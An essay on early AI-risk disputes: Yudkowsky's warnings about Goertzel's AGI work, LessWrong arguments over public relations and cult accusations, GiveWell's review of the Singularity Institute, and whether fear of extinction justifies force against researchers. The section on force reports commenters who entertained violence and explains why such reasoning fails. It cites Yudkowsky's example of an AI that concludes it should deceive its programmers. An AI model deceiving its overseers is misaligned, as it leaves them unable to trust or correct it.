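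Three years later the Institute helped to pay for OpenCog. While Goertzel was still the Institute's Director of Research, the reader who had quoted the Novamente line asked how he and Yudkowsky had settled their argument. Yudkowsky replied that each was convinced the other was "mostly harmless". Somebody asked whether he thought this because Goertzel's reasoning was fairly sane or because Goertzel seemed unable to succeed, and Yudkowsky said it was entirely because Goertzel seemed unable to succeed. He had not withdrawn the prediction, but he did not expect Novamente's successor to be finished. Another reader asked why the Institute itself should not be regarded as an existential risk if it chose its directors so carelessly.

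### Effects, blame and intervention

Talk of this kind runs together three separate claims:

- **Effects:** the project will probably do terrible harm if it succeeds.
- **Blame:** the people building it are doing something wrong.
- **Intervention:** other people may act to stop them.

The Novamente line is only a claim about effects. It does not establish blame, which depends on what the builders knew or could have found out. In the 1840s, doctors in Vienna went straight from dissecting corpses to delivering babies, and carried a fatal infection to the mothers. While nobody understood this, the doctors caused many deaths but deserved little blame. After Ignaz Semmelweis showed in 1847 that washing hands in a chlorine solution sharply cut the death rate, doctors who refused to look at his results were much harder to excuse.

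People can also deserve blame when nothing bad happens, like a drunk driver who gets home safely. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky blamed himself this way for AI plans that never came close to working.

Goertzel's case is mixed by the Viennese standard. He had looked at everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject and asked for the missing argument, which is more than most people accused of recklessness do. Someone who examines a warning honestly and finds it weak may be mistaken without being wicked. But he had been too busy to take the AIXI test, and a critic could fairly say that someone trying to build a superhuman mind should make time for such tests.

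The comparison with the Holocaust was the most extreme form of the claim about blame, because the Holocaust was deliberate murder. The comparison has a certain logic if one counts only expected deaths. In 2010 there were about 6.9 billion people, so even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone meant 6.9 million expected deaths, more than the six million Jews whom the Nazis murdered. But by the same reasoning, anyone who delayed a useful AGI would be guilty too, since almost seven million people died every seven weeks. Goertzel's retort that his critics were killing his grandmother relies on this kind of counting. Both slogans turn an estimate of consequences into a charge of murder, though Goertzel offered his as a joke.

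Blame is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify intervention. A health inspector may close a restaurant because the water supply is contaminated, even though the owner has done nothing wrong. Before acting, people have to ask whether they have the authority, whether the action would work, and what harm it would do if they had misjudged the danger. Arguing with a builder or declining to give him money needs little justification, a law that shuts him down needs more, and force needs far more. Hoping that OpenCog would fail was not an intervention. Yudkowsky had told Goertzel in the AIXI exchange that he did not have to halt work on Novamente, only to accept that he was not yet ready to create a superhuman AI.

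### A smear or a warning?

Shortly before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a critic on LessWrong cited the Novamente line as evidence that MIRI made baseless insinuations about its competitors. The critic compared this to the software industry's "F.U.D." (fear, uncertainty and doubt), in which salespeople hint that a rival's product will fail so that nervous customers stay with the company they know. The critic thought such tactics in the operating system market had set much of the computer industry back by years.

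A defender, writing as a member of MIRI, answered that MIRI said the same of everyone, not just Goertzel, because AGI was an extremely powerful weapon and Friendly AI was extremely difficult. The defender added that MIRI had spent hundreds of pages arguing for this, and compared it to Leo Szilard, the physicist who pointed out that nuclear chain reactions could be hugely destructive as well as useful for power plants.

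Szilard's record partly supports the defence, because he applied his warning to himself. He assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and he urged physicists on his own side to stop publishing. But he also drafted the letter of August 1939 in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped to start the American bomb programme, while Germany never came close to a bomb, so even a sincere warning about a rival can speed up the development it warns against.

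One sign that could help an outsider tell a smear from a warning is whether the speaker follows the same rule. A company that spreads fear about a competitor's software goes on selling its own. According to Goertzel's 2010 essay, the Institute was doing no practical AGI work because it accepted the Scary Idea. It had also helped to fund the project that its supporters attacked, which a business would be unlikely to do for a rival it wanted to ruin. However, a rule against building AI before understanding the problem gives an advantage to whoever decides what counts as understanding it, and the Institute still hoped that somebody would build a Friendly AI first and had long intended to do so itself.

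Yudkowsky's admission that he had once been reckless himself is further evidence of sincerity, though it did not impress everyone. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader named Cormac asked how much Yudkowsky's past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, since he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure. Another reader wanted a formal definition of "Friendly", or a "quantitative anything", before taking the warnings seriously.

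Asking who gains is less helpful. The Institute lived on donations from people who feared unsafe AI, so it benefited from their fear, while builders benefit when people are reassured. *Ben Goertzel on Charity* records that when a writer asked Goertzel which charity he would give $100,000 to, he chose OpenCog, though he said that with $100 million he would have to look into other charities as well. Most people who devote their careers to a cause both believe in it and make their living from it. Their interest is a good reason to check what they say, but it seldom shows who is right.

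Yudkowsky's motives in attacking Goertzel's ideas were unusual for a competitor. In the AIXI exchange, he wondered whether persuading everyone except the man attached to a theory might damage that man's public image and so alarm him into working out a firm basis for the theory. A company might consider harming a rival's reputation to drive away its customers, but Yudkowsky wanted Goertzel to do more safety research.

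An accusation of this kind is best judged by whether the accuser gives the accused something to answer. Yudkowsky's early warnings were weak by this standard, since he asked Goertzel to give weight to a theory that Goertzel could not read. Hibbard did better in his dispute with Yudkowsky. On his page he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason, but he also linked to Yudkowsky's replies so that readers could judge for themselves. By 2014 MIRI could point to a large body of published argument, so even an opponent who thought the argument was wrong could no longer fairly call the accusation baseless.

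Builders still complain that they have no definite argument to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, began a reply to their critics, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." They said there was no standard version of the argument, so they responded to the nearest thing to one, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they described as vague theory illustrated by parables. They could at least quote and dispute the book's claims, whereas Goertzel had to assemble the argument himself in 2010.

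### Do such claims put people off?

In August 2010, a graduate student in pure mathematics argued on LessWrong that the Institute's style was itself dangerous. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* argues that listeners generalize their reactions. When they find a speaker's claim incredible, whether or not it is true, they think a little less of everything else the speaker stands for. If the speaker is known for warning about human extinction, the whole subject loses credibility. Listeners are especially hostile if they suspect that the speaker is seeking status. People who never heard the original claim also avoid the topic so that nobody will associate them with it.

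The student's main example was a remark Yudkowsky had made about his own importance. He had said that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would have the job of recognising another Yudkowsky if one turned up. Most of the clever people the student knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and the student thought they had become less willing to consider extinction risks. The student concluded that Yudkowsky had increased existential risk and that giving money to the Institute probably did too, and advised donors to hold back until the Institute required its staff to be more careful.

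Although the student wanted less alarming talk, they accused the Institute of endangering everyone. They still called Yudkowsky an admirable person who would never knowingly raise the risk, and attributed the problem to social naivety.

Shulman thought the Institute had done some damage of this kind but more good. The student understood Vassar to think that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be of much use anyway, but allowed that this might be a misunderstanding. One new reader called the post an understatement. Yudkowsky's writing had led him to take the risks seriously, but what he called the abuse of Roko, who then left the site, had made him wonder whether he wanted to be associated with it at all.

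Nobody had counted how many people Yudkowsky recruited or repelled, and both sides saw a biased sample. The student met mathematicians he had repelled, while the Institute met people he had recruited. Suppose a thousand people hear him, 20 start to help, and 200 are put off. If each of those 200 had a 5% chance of helping one day and his remarks halve it, the cause gains 20 helpers and loses five. If the chance had been 20%, the cause would lose 20, which cancels the gain. The net effect depends on how likely the offended listeners were to help in the first place, which neither Shulman nor the student could have known.

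Vladimir Nesov raised a different objection, that a person's level of certainty is "not up for grabs" and that appearing less certain than one is amounts to lying. In October of that year, the student replied in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* that a speaker can give the reasons first and the conclusion afterwards, which sounds less certain but hides nothing. This is a good answer for someone who has the reasons ready, but it would not have helped Yudkowsky in his argument with Goertzel, when most of his reasons were unpublished.

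Most of that second post lists the student's own mistakes in the campaign against the Institute. The student had begun the campaign during the Institute's annual conference, which looked like an ambush and left the staff no time to respond. The student had also written while angry, made personal criticisms before trying anything gentler, and included no praise, which led readers to assume a hidden agenda. The student talked at length with Shulman only after publishing, and then discovered "crucial misconceptions" about what the Institute did. Some of its policies were better than they had looked. Showing him the drafts first would have prevented much of this.

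In February 2014 the student added a note to *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, saying that it had rested on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the Institute. The student wrote that the concerns had been legitimate but less important than they had seemed, and that they did not apply to MIRI as it was in 2014. The student took back much of the judgement on the Institute, but not the theory that incredible claims drive listeners away from a subject.

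Goertzel's experience gives that theory some support. When commenters compared him to a mass murderer, he replied with a joke about his grandmother. In a 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, which the two began by listing what they agreed on, he said he would stop his work if somebody showed him that it would most probably be destructive.

### A company that warns and builds

In 2010, the Institute warned about AGI but was not building it, whereas Anthropic both warns about advanced AI and builds it. A hypothetical group of critics could sign a statement saying that Anthropic is unsafe because it works at the front of a field it calls dangerous.

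Such an accusation would be easier to assess than the ones Goertzel faced, because anyone can compare Anthropic's public warnings with the models it releases. It would also be narrower, since "not safe" is a much weaker claim than "we all die". Critics would be judging Anthropic by its own warnings, a standard Yudkowsky's Institute had mostly met in 2010 by not building AI.

Anthropic could answer with Amodei's argument that a leading company can push the others to be more careful. But that argument holds only if a careful company does more good by competing than by staying out, and a company that exaggerated its fears would make the same argument.

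The two sides would also use different standards. The critics would judge Anthropic as Yudkowsky judged Corwin's company in 2004, by whether it is adequate, not whether it is the best. Amodei mainly argues by comparison with what other companies would do without Anthropic. Anthropic could be more careful than all its rivals and still not be safe, so evidence that it is better than OpenAI or Google would not refute the critics. Nor would their accusation be a reason to prefer either of those companies.

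A long list of signatures also wouldn't show what anyone should do about it. A safety researcher who signed because Anthropic is building dangerous systems would want it to slow down. Someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible might sign because Anthropic's warnings look like a way to hold back competitors, and might only want the company to stop frightening people.

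## Does a belief in extinction justify force against researchers?

Most people accept that police may shoot a gunman to stop him from killing a crowd. Many would accept it even if he is deluded and means no harm, because the crowd is in just as much danger. Someone convinced that an AGI project will kill everybody could reason the same way about the people building it. A prediction of harm doesn't by itself justify force, but it is fair to ask why force would be acceptable to save a crowd and not to save eight billion people.

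Opponents of the AI-risk movement sometimes argue that people who really expected AI to kill everyone would be attacking laboratories, and that since they don't, they can't be serious. Yudkowsky has answered with a comparison to 1945, when many people expected the spread of nuclear weapons to end in a terrible war. They worked on treaties rather than attacking uranium-mining companies, because attacks would not have stopped the spread.

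### The "Sarah Connor" thread

In early May 2011, LessWrong users argued about this question under a post called *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk*. Sarah Connor is the heroine of the *Terminator* films, who at one point sets out to kill an engineer because his work will lead to a war between machines and humans. The post began with the familiar worry that a project ignoring safety will probably finish first.

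The author removed the rest after readers objected, and explained that they had been "deep in an armchair", thinking about a hypothetical problem, and were not proposing practical measures. The only solution they could see was "morally abhorrent", and they had hoped somebody would suggest a better one.

Several readers wanted the post removed. One asked everybody to vote it down "to oblivion" unless the author deleted it. Another had been unhappy about an earlier act of censorship on the site but thought this case was different because the comments might create legal liability. A reader who disagreed argued that hiding the thread would also hide the arguments against violence, and that somebody might die because an attacker had never read them.

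One commenter quoted an old rule of Yudkowsky's, "Bad argument gets counterargument. Does not get bullet", which he had stressed by repeating the word "never". Another rejected it as a universal rule, imagining a slave-owning country where a popular orator is winning support for atrocities against the slaves. This commenter thought it would be right to assassinate him. They also saw no special reason to let an opponent throw the first punch, since it may kill you. Somebody replied that people often expect a punch that never comes, and that if everyone waits, perhaps nobody gets hit.

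This commenter, the thread's main defender of striking first, became much more cautious when others pressed them about AI. They did not consider themselves qualified to decide on drastic measures. They said they would at most alert the intelligence services and make sure competent AI researchers advised those services, which would have left the decision to a government.

### Why an attack would probably make things worse

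Carl Shulman wrote the reply that other readers most admired. He said that in any plausible situation, the attacker's actions would have "an almost certain effect of worsening the prospects for humanity", in return for an unlikely and limited gain. He thought hypothetical cases were misleading because they require people to assume that an act with bad consequences has good ones.

Force against researchers has limited benefit because other people can carry on the work. Suppose there are five AGI projects, and each has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 67%. Removing one project would lower that to 59%, or by less if the other four hired its staff or bought its computers. In 2026, Yudkowsky made the same point about current companies, arguing that a company would replace a lost executive and that the chips would go to another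 buyer.

The harms of using force are easier to foresee. Governments might treat peaceful critics as a security problem, and laboratories might shut out the outsiders who check their work. A builder who expects an attack also has a reason to finish sooner.

Research on political movements partly supports Shulman. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that about 53% of the nonviolent campaigns they studied from 1900 to 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. But most of those campaigns were attempts to replace a government or win independence, and groups may turn to violence because their goals are already harder to achieve. In 2021 Orazani and colleagues pooled experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Reading about nonviolent protests increased support for the cause, while reading about violent ones had no clear effect.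 These experiments are better evidence that violent protesters miss a chance to gain support than that violence always damages their cause.

### When people think they are the exception

Another reply concerns the person who decides to attack. Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (October 2008) discusses rules that people should keep even when their own reasoning says that breaking them would do good. It begins with an unfinished AI whose goals may contain mistakes. If the AI concludes that it ought to deceive its programmers, it should shut down automatically, because a faulty goal is a much more likely explanation than a real need for deception. The AI should not be able to reconsider the shutdown, because the same fault would affect that reasoning too.

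Yudkowsky thought humans needed similar rules because they run on "corrupted hardware". A person who decides to rob banks for the greater good is more likely to have deceived himself than to have found a case where robbery is right. Some acts also go badly wrong in ways the person never considered. A commenter in the 2011 thread applied this reasoning to killing a nonviolent person to save the world, writing that countless people have believed they had to do so and that "we have no evidence that those thoughts have ever been correct".

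Suppose, generously, that one in 10,000 such convictions is true. The odds in favour of any one of them are then 1 to 9,999. Evidence that is 100 times as likely to turn up when the conviction is true as when it is false raises the odds to 100 to 9,999, which is still only about a 1% chance. A person also has to judge how strong the evidence is, and if they have overrated it tenfold, the chance is about 0.1%. For an even chance, the evidence would have to be about 10,000 times as likely when the conviction is true, rather than 100 times.

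Weighing one life against a 1% chance of saving eight billion people, or 80 million expected survivors, leaves out what happens in the other 99% of cases. Suppose an attacker who is right lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and an attacker who is wrong raises it by only 0.02 points, for example by discrediting everyone who wants AI regulated. The expected reduction is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 points and the expected increase is 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.02 points, so the attack makes extinction more likely on average. Nobody can measure effects that small, so anyone doing this calculation will tend to get the answer they already wanted, which is a good reason to have a rule instead.

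Yudkowsky argued that people who think they have corrected for their own bias made the correction with the same unreliable brain that produced it. He added that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always seem to want looser rules.

But Yudkowsky did not endorse absolute rules. He described how Norwegian saboteurs sank a civilian ferry during the Second World War to keep a shipment of heavy water from Germany's nuclear programme. Eighteen people died, and he thought Germany very likely would not have built a bomb anyway, yet he wrote that he "can't say a word against it". This is hard to reconcile with a rule worded in absolutes. However, the saboteurs were at war and had approval from their commanders in London, so they were not relying only on their own judgement.

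### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that relying on one's own judgement is dangerous even for sane, careful and well-meaning people. If several people could each take a drastic step alone, it happens as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea, so the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the step's value.

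For example, suppose five people independently estimate the value of a harmful act whose true value is −1. Their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each has a 16% chance of thinking the act would do good. The table compares this with a beneficial act whose true value is +1.

| Who must approve | Harmful act goes ahead | Beneficial act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | Over 99.9% |
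| At least three | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote prevents nearly all the mistakes of acting alone and loses few of the benefits. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concluded that people who could each act alone should give more weight to what others in the group would decide. A person thinking of attacking a laboratory should therefore consider that thousands of others have heard the same warnings and fear the same outcome, but have decided against an attack.

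The unilateralist's curse also applies to builders. If many teams could launch an AGI, the first launch may come from the team that most overrates the safety of its own design. A builder who dismisses everyone else's doubts is relying on one person's judgement too.

### Trust and loose talk

One commenter in the 2011 thread gave a reason for restraint that holds even if everyone's judgement is good. They wrote that "if you predictably have no ethics when the world is at stake," other people, including your allies, won't trust you when you think it is. AI safety depends heavily on such trust. No laboratory would let in an outside assessor who might use what they learned to attack it, and rival governments would not accept inspectors who felt free to break any promise.

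The commenter who defended striking first suggested paying "lip service" to the rule and ignoring it when the time came. This could work only if it stayed secret, but the commenter proposed it on a public website. Once outsiders know that some believers think this way, they have less reason to trust any believer's promise of nonviolence.

Shulman also worried that such discussions could give encouragement and direction to "mentally unstable people who don't think things through". He saw this as the real danger, and did not expect rational people to commit terrible acts after careful calculation. Another commenter pointed out that the AI researchers were real people, unlike the fat man on the railway bridge in the stock ethics example, and said that Goertzel had reported at least two death threats from people who had read the Singularity Institute's arguments. The report of threats was second-hand,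 but it helps explain why some readers reacted so strongly to a thought experiment.

This is a reason not to speculate in public about whom to attack, but a much weaker reason to keep quiet about the danger of AI or about why violence is wrong.

### If the danger were certain

Suppose someone knew that AGI would kill everyone unless the world changed course. They would still need to know that an attack would change its course and that nothing gentler could. If an attack has a 1% chance of working, and there is a 10% chance that nothing gentler could work even if the attack would, then the case for attacking has a 0.1% chance of being sound. Most of the doubt about human judgement therefore remains. Shulman's reply also still holds, because an attack could destroy the political support that a change of course depends on. Trust would matter even more, since certain catastrophe would make agreement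 between rivals more urgent.

A philosopher can remove these doubts too by assuming that the attack is certain to succeed and that nothing else could. The objections about consequences then mostly fail. The remaining objection is that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the consequences. Many people hold this view, though others would treat the case like that of the gunman.

But the example of the gunman is persuasive because the police can see the gun, the gunman is about to fire, and stopping him ends the danger. The law on defending others usually requires an imminent threat and no reasonable alternative for the same reason. In 2011, one commenter asked under what conditions a human being could "reliably know" such things about an AI project, and nobody in the thread described any.

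### Treaties and private violence

In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should ban large AI training runs everywhere and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some critics read this as calling on anyone who agreed with him to use violence. He replied that he meant force by governments to uphold an international agreement, and only if diplomacy failed.

In 2026 he explained that the difference mattered to him because, under a good law, people know in advance what will lead to force against them and can avoid it by obeying. They can't avoid private violence this way, because it may come from anyone and for any reason. He also thought that only governments could make a ban work everywhere, and that a ban in one place would achieve little because a superintelligence built elsewhere would be just as deadly.

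Force can be predictable without being legitimate. A gangster who collects protection money on the first of every month is predictable, and shopkeepers can avoid a beating by paying him. Governments can be capricious, and rebels sometimes defend the law against them. England's Parliament fought Charles I in the 1640s partly because it believed the king had broken the country's laws.

A harder objection is that the treaty would be enforced against countries that never signed it. Their citizens would have had no say in it, and an airstrike could kill some of them and start a war. Yudkowsky wanted the signatories to give such a country a clear warning, and he doubted that even North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons. He was guessing how one government would behave in a crisis, and millions of people could die if he was wrong.

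The better argument for the distinction is that a treaty subjects the decision to more checks. Several governments with different interests have to agree, and their experts can dispute the evidence in public before anyone uses force. A treaty is closer to the table's rows where three or five people must approve, while a private attack belongs in the first row. This argument does not justify every strike that a treaty might allow, and it does not support a government that acts alone.

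Some people ask what those who believe AI will cause extinction should do if governments refuse to act. A refusal may be foolish or corrupt, but it may also mean that informed people have looked at the same arguments and found them weak. Either way, an attack would not make governments more likely to act.

### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the fire reached an exterior gate, and less than an hour later the man allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was injured.

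Federal officials allege that he was carrying a document in which he wrote that he planned to kill Altman. According to the complaint, the document referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI and appeared to name the heads of other AI companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). State prosecutors charged him with offences including attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges. District attorney Brooke Jenkins called the incident "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life" (Bloomberg Government, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026).

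The man has pleaded not guilty. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been having an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows treatment instead of prosecution. His lawyers were not seeking it at that time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

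San Francisco police also responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to records seen by *Wall Street Journal* reporters Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. That month, another man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's employees as punishment for a supposed theft. His alleged grievance was not a fear of extinction, so warnings about AI cannot explain all the threats.

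### Do warnings of extinction share the blame?

After the attack on Altman's home, some critics blamed the people who warn that AI could kill everyone. They argue that such warnings give listeners a motive for murder, and that a speaker with a large enough audience should expect somebody to act on them. They can point to the words about extinction in the federal complaint. Some call this "stochastic terrorism", meaning public speech that makes violence likely even though nobody can predict who will commit it.

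Advocates of AI safety answered that they had condemned violence for years and did so again after the attack. In 2025, one of them had phoned AI companies' security teams to warn about a former leader of the protest group Stop AI, who had disappeared after hinting at violence against OpenAI. Advocates also argued that society can't let its most unstable members decide which dangers other people may discuss. Altman himself had signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

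Both sides may be partly right about causes. If ten million people hear a warning and one in five million responds with violence, there will be two attackers, and the speaker cannot know who they are. But the same is true of warnings about abortion, climate change or immigration, and a warning can contribute to a crime without the speaker being at fault. If the defence is right about the accused man's psychosis, his case is weaker evidence of how ordinary listeners respond.

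The critics have a stronger case against a speaker who praises attackers, singles out individuals as deserving harm, or claims far more certainty than the evidence supports. Yudkowsky accepted that society has reason to be suspicious of any movement that seems to gain from violence, because otherwise its leaders could secretly encourage attacks and then disown them. He thought the other side had gained in this case. He noted that some supporters of faster AI development had taunted people who feared extinction for not being violent, both before and after the attack.

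## How small groups judged expertise and handled dissent

Most people who heard the argument that AGI would probably kill everyone could not check it. On other technical questions they would have asked the experts, but around 2010 few AI researchers had studied this one, and Yudkowsky thought that those who dismissed the argument reasoned poorly. A small community was therefore judging a whole research field from outside it. Members of the community, and then outsiders, began to ask what qualified it to do so.

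### What newcomers had to read

The community's core texts were the Sequences, more than a million words of essays on reasoning, physics and AI that Yudkowsky had written for Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. In August 2010 a German reader who donated to the Institute asked how anyone was supposed to judge them. *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* compares the Institute's case to a "castle in the air", a set of estimates that support one another but may rest on nothing. The reader could follow many of the arguments but could not tell whether they were sound or only consistent, as good fiction is. No third party had examined them. The reader also asked why, if the danger was so great, people such as Hanson, Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky weren't giving the Institute all they had.

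Yudkowsky answered mostly with a reading list, which included his debate with Hanson and his essays on quantum mechanics. He said scientists had no reason to review very long arguments, since they would gain no prestige from it. He thought good reasoning was very rare, and that anyone who read enough would either sense that the site's reasoning was good or be able to follow the arguments directly. He wrote that few people took a claim apart and examined each piece, and that anyone who did not "isn't treated by us as a commensurable voice with those who do".

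It is reasonable to ask critics to read what they criticize, but someone who read the Sequences and remained unconvinced had no outside test to support him, and believers could always say that he had not read enough. Medical students also have to read a great deal, but they can see whether patients recover, and examiners they did not choose test them. Counting only people who finish the reading as informed also distorts how much informed people appear to agree. Suppose 1,000 people start reading, 50 finish, and 45 of those agree with the author. Agreement among those who finished is 90%. But if 200 of the others stopped because they found the arguments weak, the people who judged against the author outnumber his supporters by more than four to one.

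The German reader wanted the Institute to publish its probability estimates and explain how it had reached them. One defender replied, "I think you just want a brochure." A charity that asks for money to prevent extinction should probably have a brochure explaining its reasoning. The reader also said that academics who looked at the site had found only "internal logic" without references.

The replies also show what supporters gained from belonging. One donor with only an upper-middle-class income had covered more than 3% of the Institute's costs for the year. On a budget of $500,000, that is about $15,000, which would be small for a large charity. The donor liked that the Institute provided "a tribe" and believed that almost nobody else cared about the big picture, but still thought the Institute was very likely to fail.

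### Self-doubt and arrogance

The belief that you have seen a danger everybody else has missed is attractive even if it is false, because being right would make you one of the most important people alive. The graduate student who had accused the Institute of bad public relations discussed this appeal in *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010). In high school, the student had believed that God had chosen them to save the human race. They concluded that people fit new information into whatever story flatters them most, and that the only protection is to take pride in doubting oneself, so that admitting a mistake brings some reward. Yudkowsky had instead told readers to take no pride in confessing their biases and to say what they planned to do about them.

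The student suspected that Yudkowsky thought he was the most important person in history, and noted that he had not denied it when someone said so. After another reader pointed to an essay in which Yudkowsky had doubted his own abilities, the student added a correction and became less sure.

A reader who himself worked on Friendly AI replied that thinking highly of your own work doesn't show that you are deluded. He argued that if the world is in danger, Friendly AI would save it and hardly anyone is working on it, then even a small contribution matters more than most people's jobs. All of these claims are about the world except the claim to be contributing, which is about the person. The student agreed with almost all of this. But the argument doesn't remove the original worry, because someone who enjoys feeling important also has a motive to believe the claims about the world.

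In January 2012 Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, raised the matter himself in a post called *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*. Several commenters told the Institute to publish mathematical results, and one pointed out that the science fiction writer Greg Egan had co-written a paper on quantum gravity. When Muehlhauser listed Yudkowsky's achievements, including the Sequences and a very popular Harry Potter story, a commenter replied that "regular" people would see some esoteric blog posts and a rewritten children's book. Another suggested letting Yudkowsky make all the arrogant statements, since people already expected them from him. A reader objected to a related suggestion that colleagues ghost-write such statements for him, saying it would make the Institute too much like Scientology.

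### Scoring LessWrong against lists of cult features

After Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post in 2010, readers had already warned that outsiders would take LessWrong for a cult. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* answered that Wikipedia gave seven published checklists for recognising cults and that movements such as transhumanism fitted none of them. Another checked LessWrong against two of the lists, one by the sociologist Eileen Barker and one by the writer Shirley Harrison, and concluded that it was a likely cult on both.

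This critic said that many members relied on Yudkowsky's conclusions without understanding the mathematics, and that some had signed up for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of revival) on his and Hanson's advice. The critic also said that religion was a "common whipping-boy", that members felt superior to their families, and that Yudkowsky was devoted to a single goal, but found no claim of divine authority.

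A defender scored the same lists and found that two to four of Barker's six features applied, and two to six of Harrison's eight, but only one of them strongly. Most people on the site had not signed up for cryonics, and those who argued against it got upvotes. The defender also promised to give $50 to charity if Yudkowsky's salary was far above the average for researchers at similar non-profits. Somebody looked up the tax filing and found $88,610 for 2008, compared with a median income of $69,000 where he lived. That didn't settle the bet, which depended on what similar non-profits paid their researchers.

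The two disagreed because the lists set no threshold for how strongly a feature must apply or how many features a group needs. The lists also lack a comparison with groups that are not cults. Barker's list includes devotion to one goal, which also describes most campaigning charities. If 80% of cults and 60% of ordinary campaigns have that feature, finding it should raise a 10% suspicion that a group is a cult to only about 13%. A commenter on Muehlhauser's 2012 post suggested the better method of comparing what one saw with what one would see if the Institute's staff had deceived themselves and invented the whole subject to raise money. Somebody replied that such a group would not have hired Muehlhauser.

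### An outsider looks for evidence

GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky co-founded, had been hearing from the Institute's supporters for some time. In August 2010, a reader of its blog asked what would happen if a charity that tried to prevent extinction ended up causing it (GiveWell (2010)). Large stakes don't justify a donation if nobody knows whether it makes things better or worse. For example, a donation with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving the world and a two-in-a-billion chance of ending it does more expected harm than good, however much the world is worth.

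Early the next year, Karnofsky (2011) interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute. It was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could end humanity but doubted that this team could help. He wanted evidence that people outside the community could recognise, such as patents, publications or a commercially useful program for translation or speech recognition. The staff were trying to publish more, but they feared that useful AI products would help somebody build an unsafe AGI. If they were right, the Institute could not safely build the products that would best demonstrate its skill.

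The Institute's staff named Jaan Tallinn as one of their most impressive supporters. He had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas and had found nobody. Karnofsky said the people best placed to answer might be ignoring the Institute, but he thought talking with Tallinn might change his mind.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) spoke by telephone on 10 May, with Dario Amodei also on the line. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster above 10% and said the work was like trying "to defuse a bomb". Amodei said there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what people imagined, and the steps they took to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He thought the most likely outcome was that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI would not apply at all to what happened. Karnofsky added that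 people who know nothing about bombs may be unable to help the bomb squad, and might do better to work on something else.

Tallinn answered that human intelligence had already transformed the planet, so anyone who thought the Institute's work useless had to prove it. But evidence that AI will be powerful does not show that a particular group can make it safe. Amodei's 2026 comments on the models of 2023 suggest he still thinks research can come too early.

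### Karnofsky's three objections

In May 2012, after reading most of the Sequences, Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong. He recommended against giving to the Institute and set out three objections to its argument.

He began by supposing that the Institute had built an AGI with a goal it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. Cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find that the proof, or their definition of "secure", was wrong, even after decades of practice. An AGI's builders could make the same mistakes, or give it a false picture of the world, and the Institute itself argued that a small error would be fatal. Complex plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them along the way, and this plan would stake the whole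 world on an untested theory.

Karnofsky then argued that the Institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". A tool works out which action would best achieve some aim, then reports it with its likely effects and some alternatives. An "agent" works out the best action too, but then carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it scores routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. Since programmers can usually separate choosing an action from carrying it out, he expected them to be able to build a tool-like AGI, which could help them design a safe agent later. He thought that by encouraging people to build Friendly agents instead, the Institute was more likely to increase the risk of extinction than to reduce it.

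Finally, he thought the Institute's scenario required a sudden jump to AGI. If specialised programs improved steadily instead, he expected them to change the world and people's understanding of AI so much that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be obsolete. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

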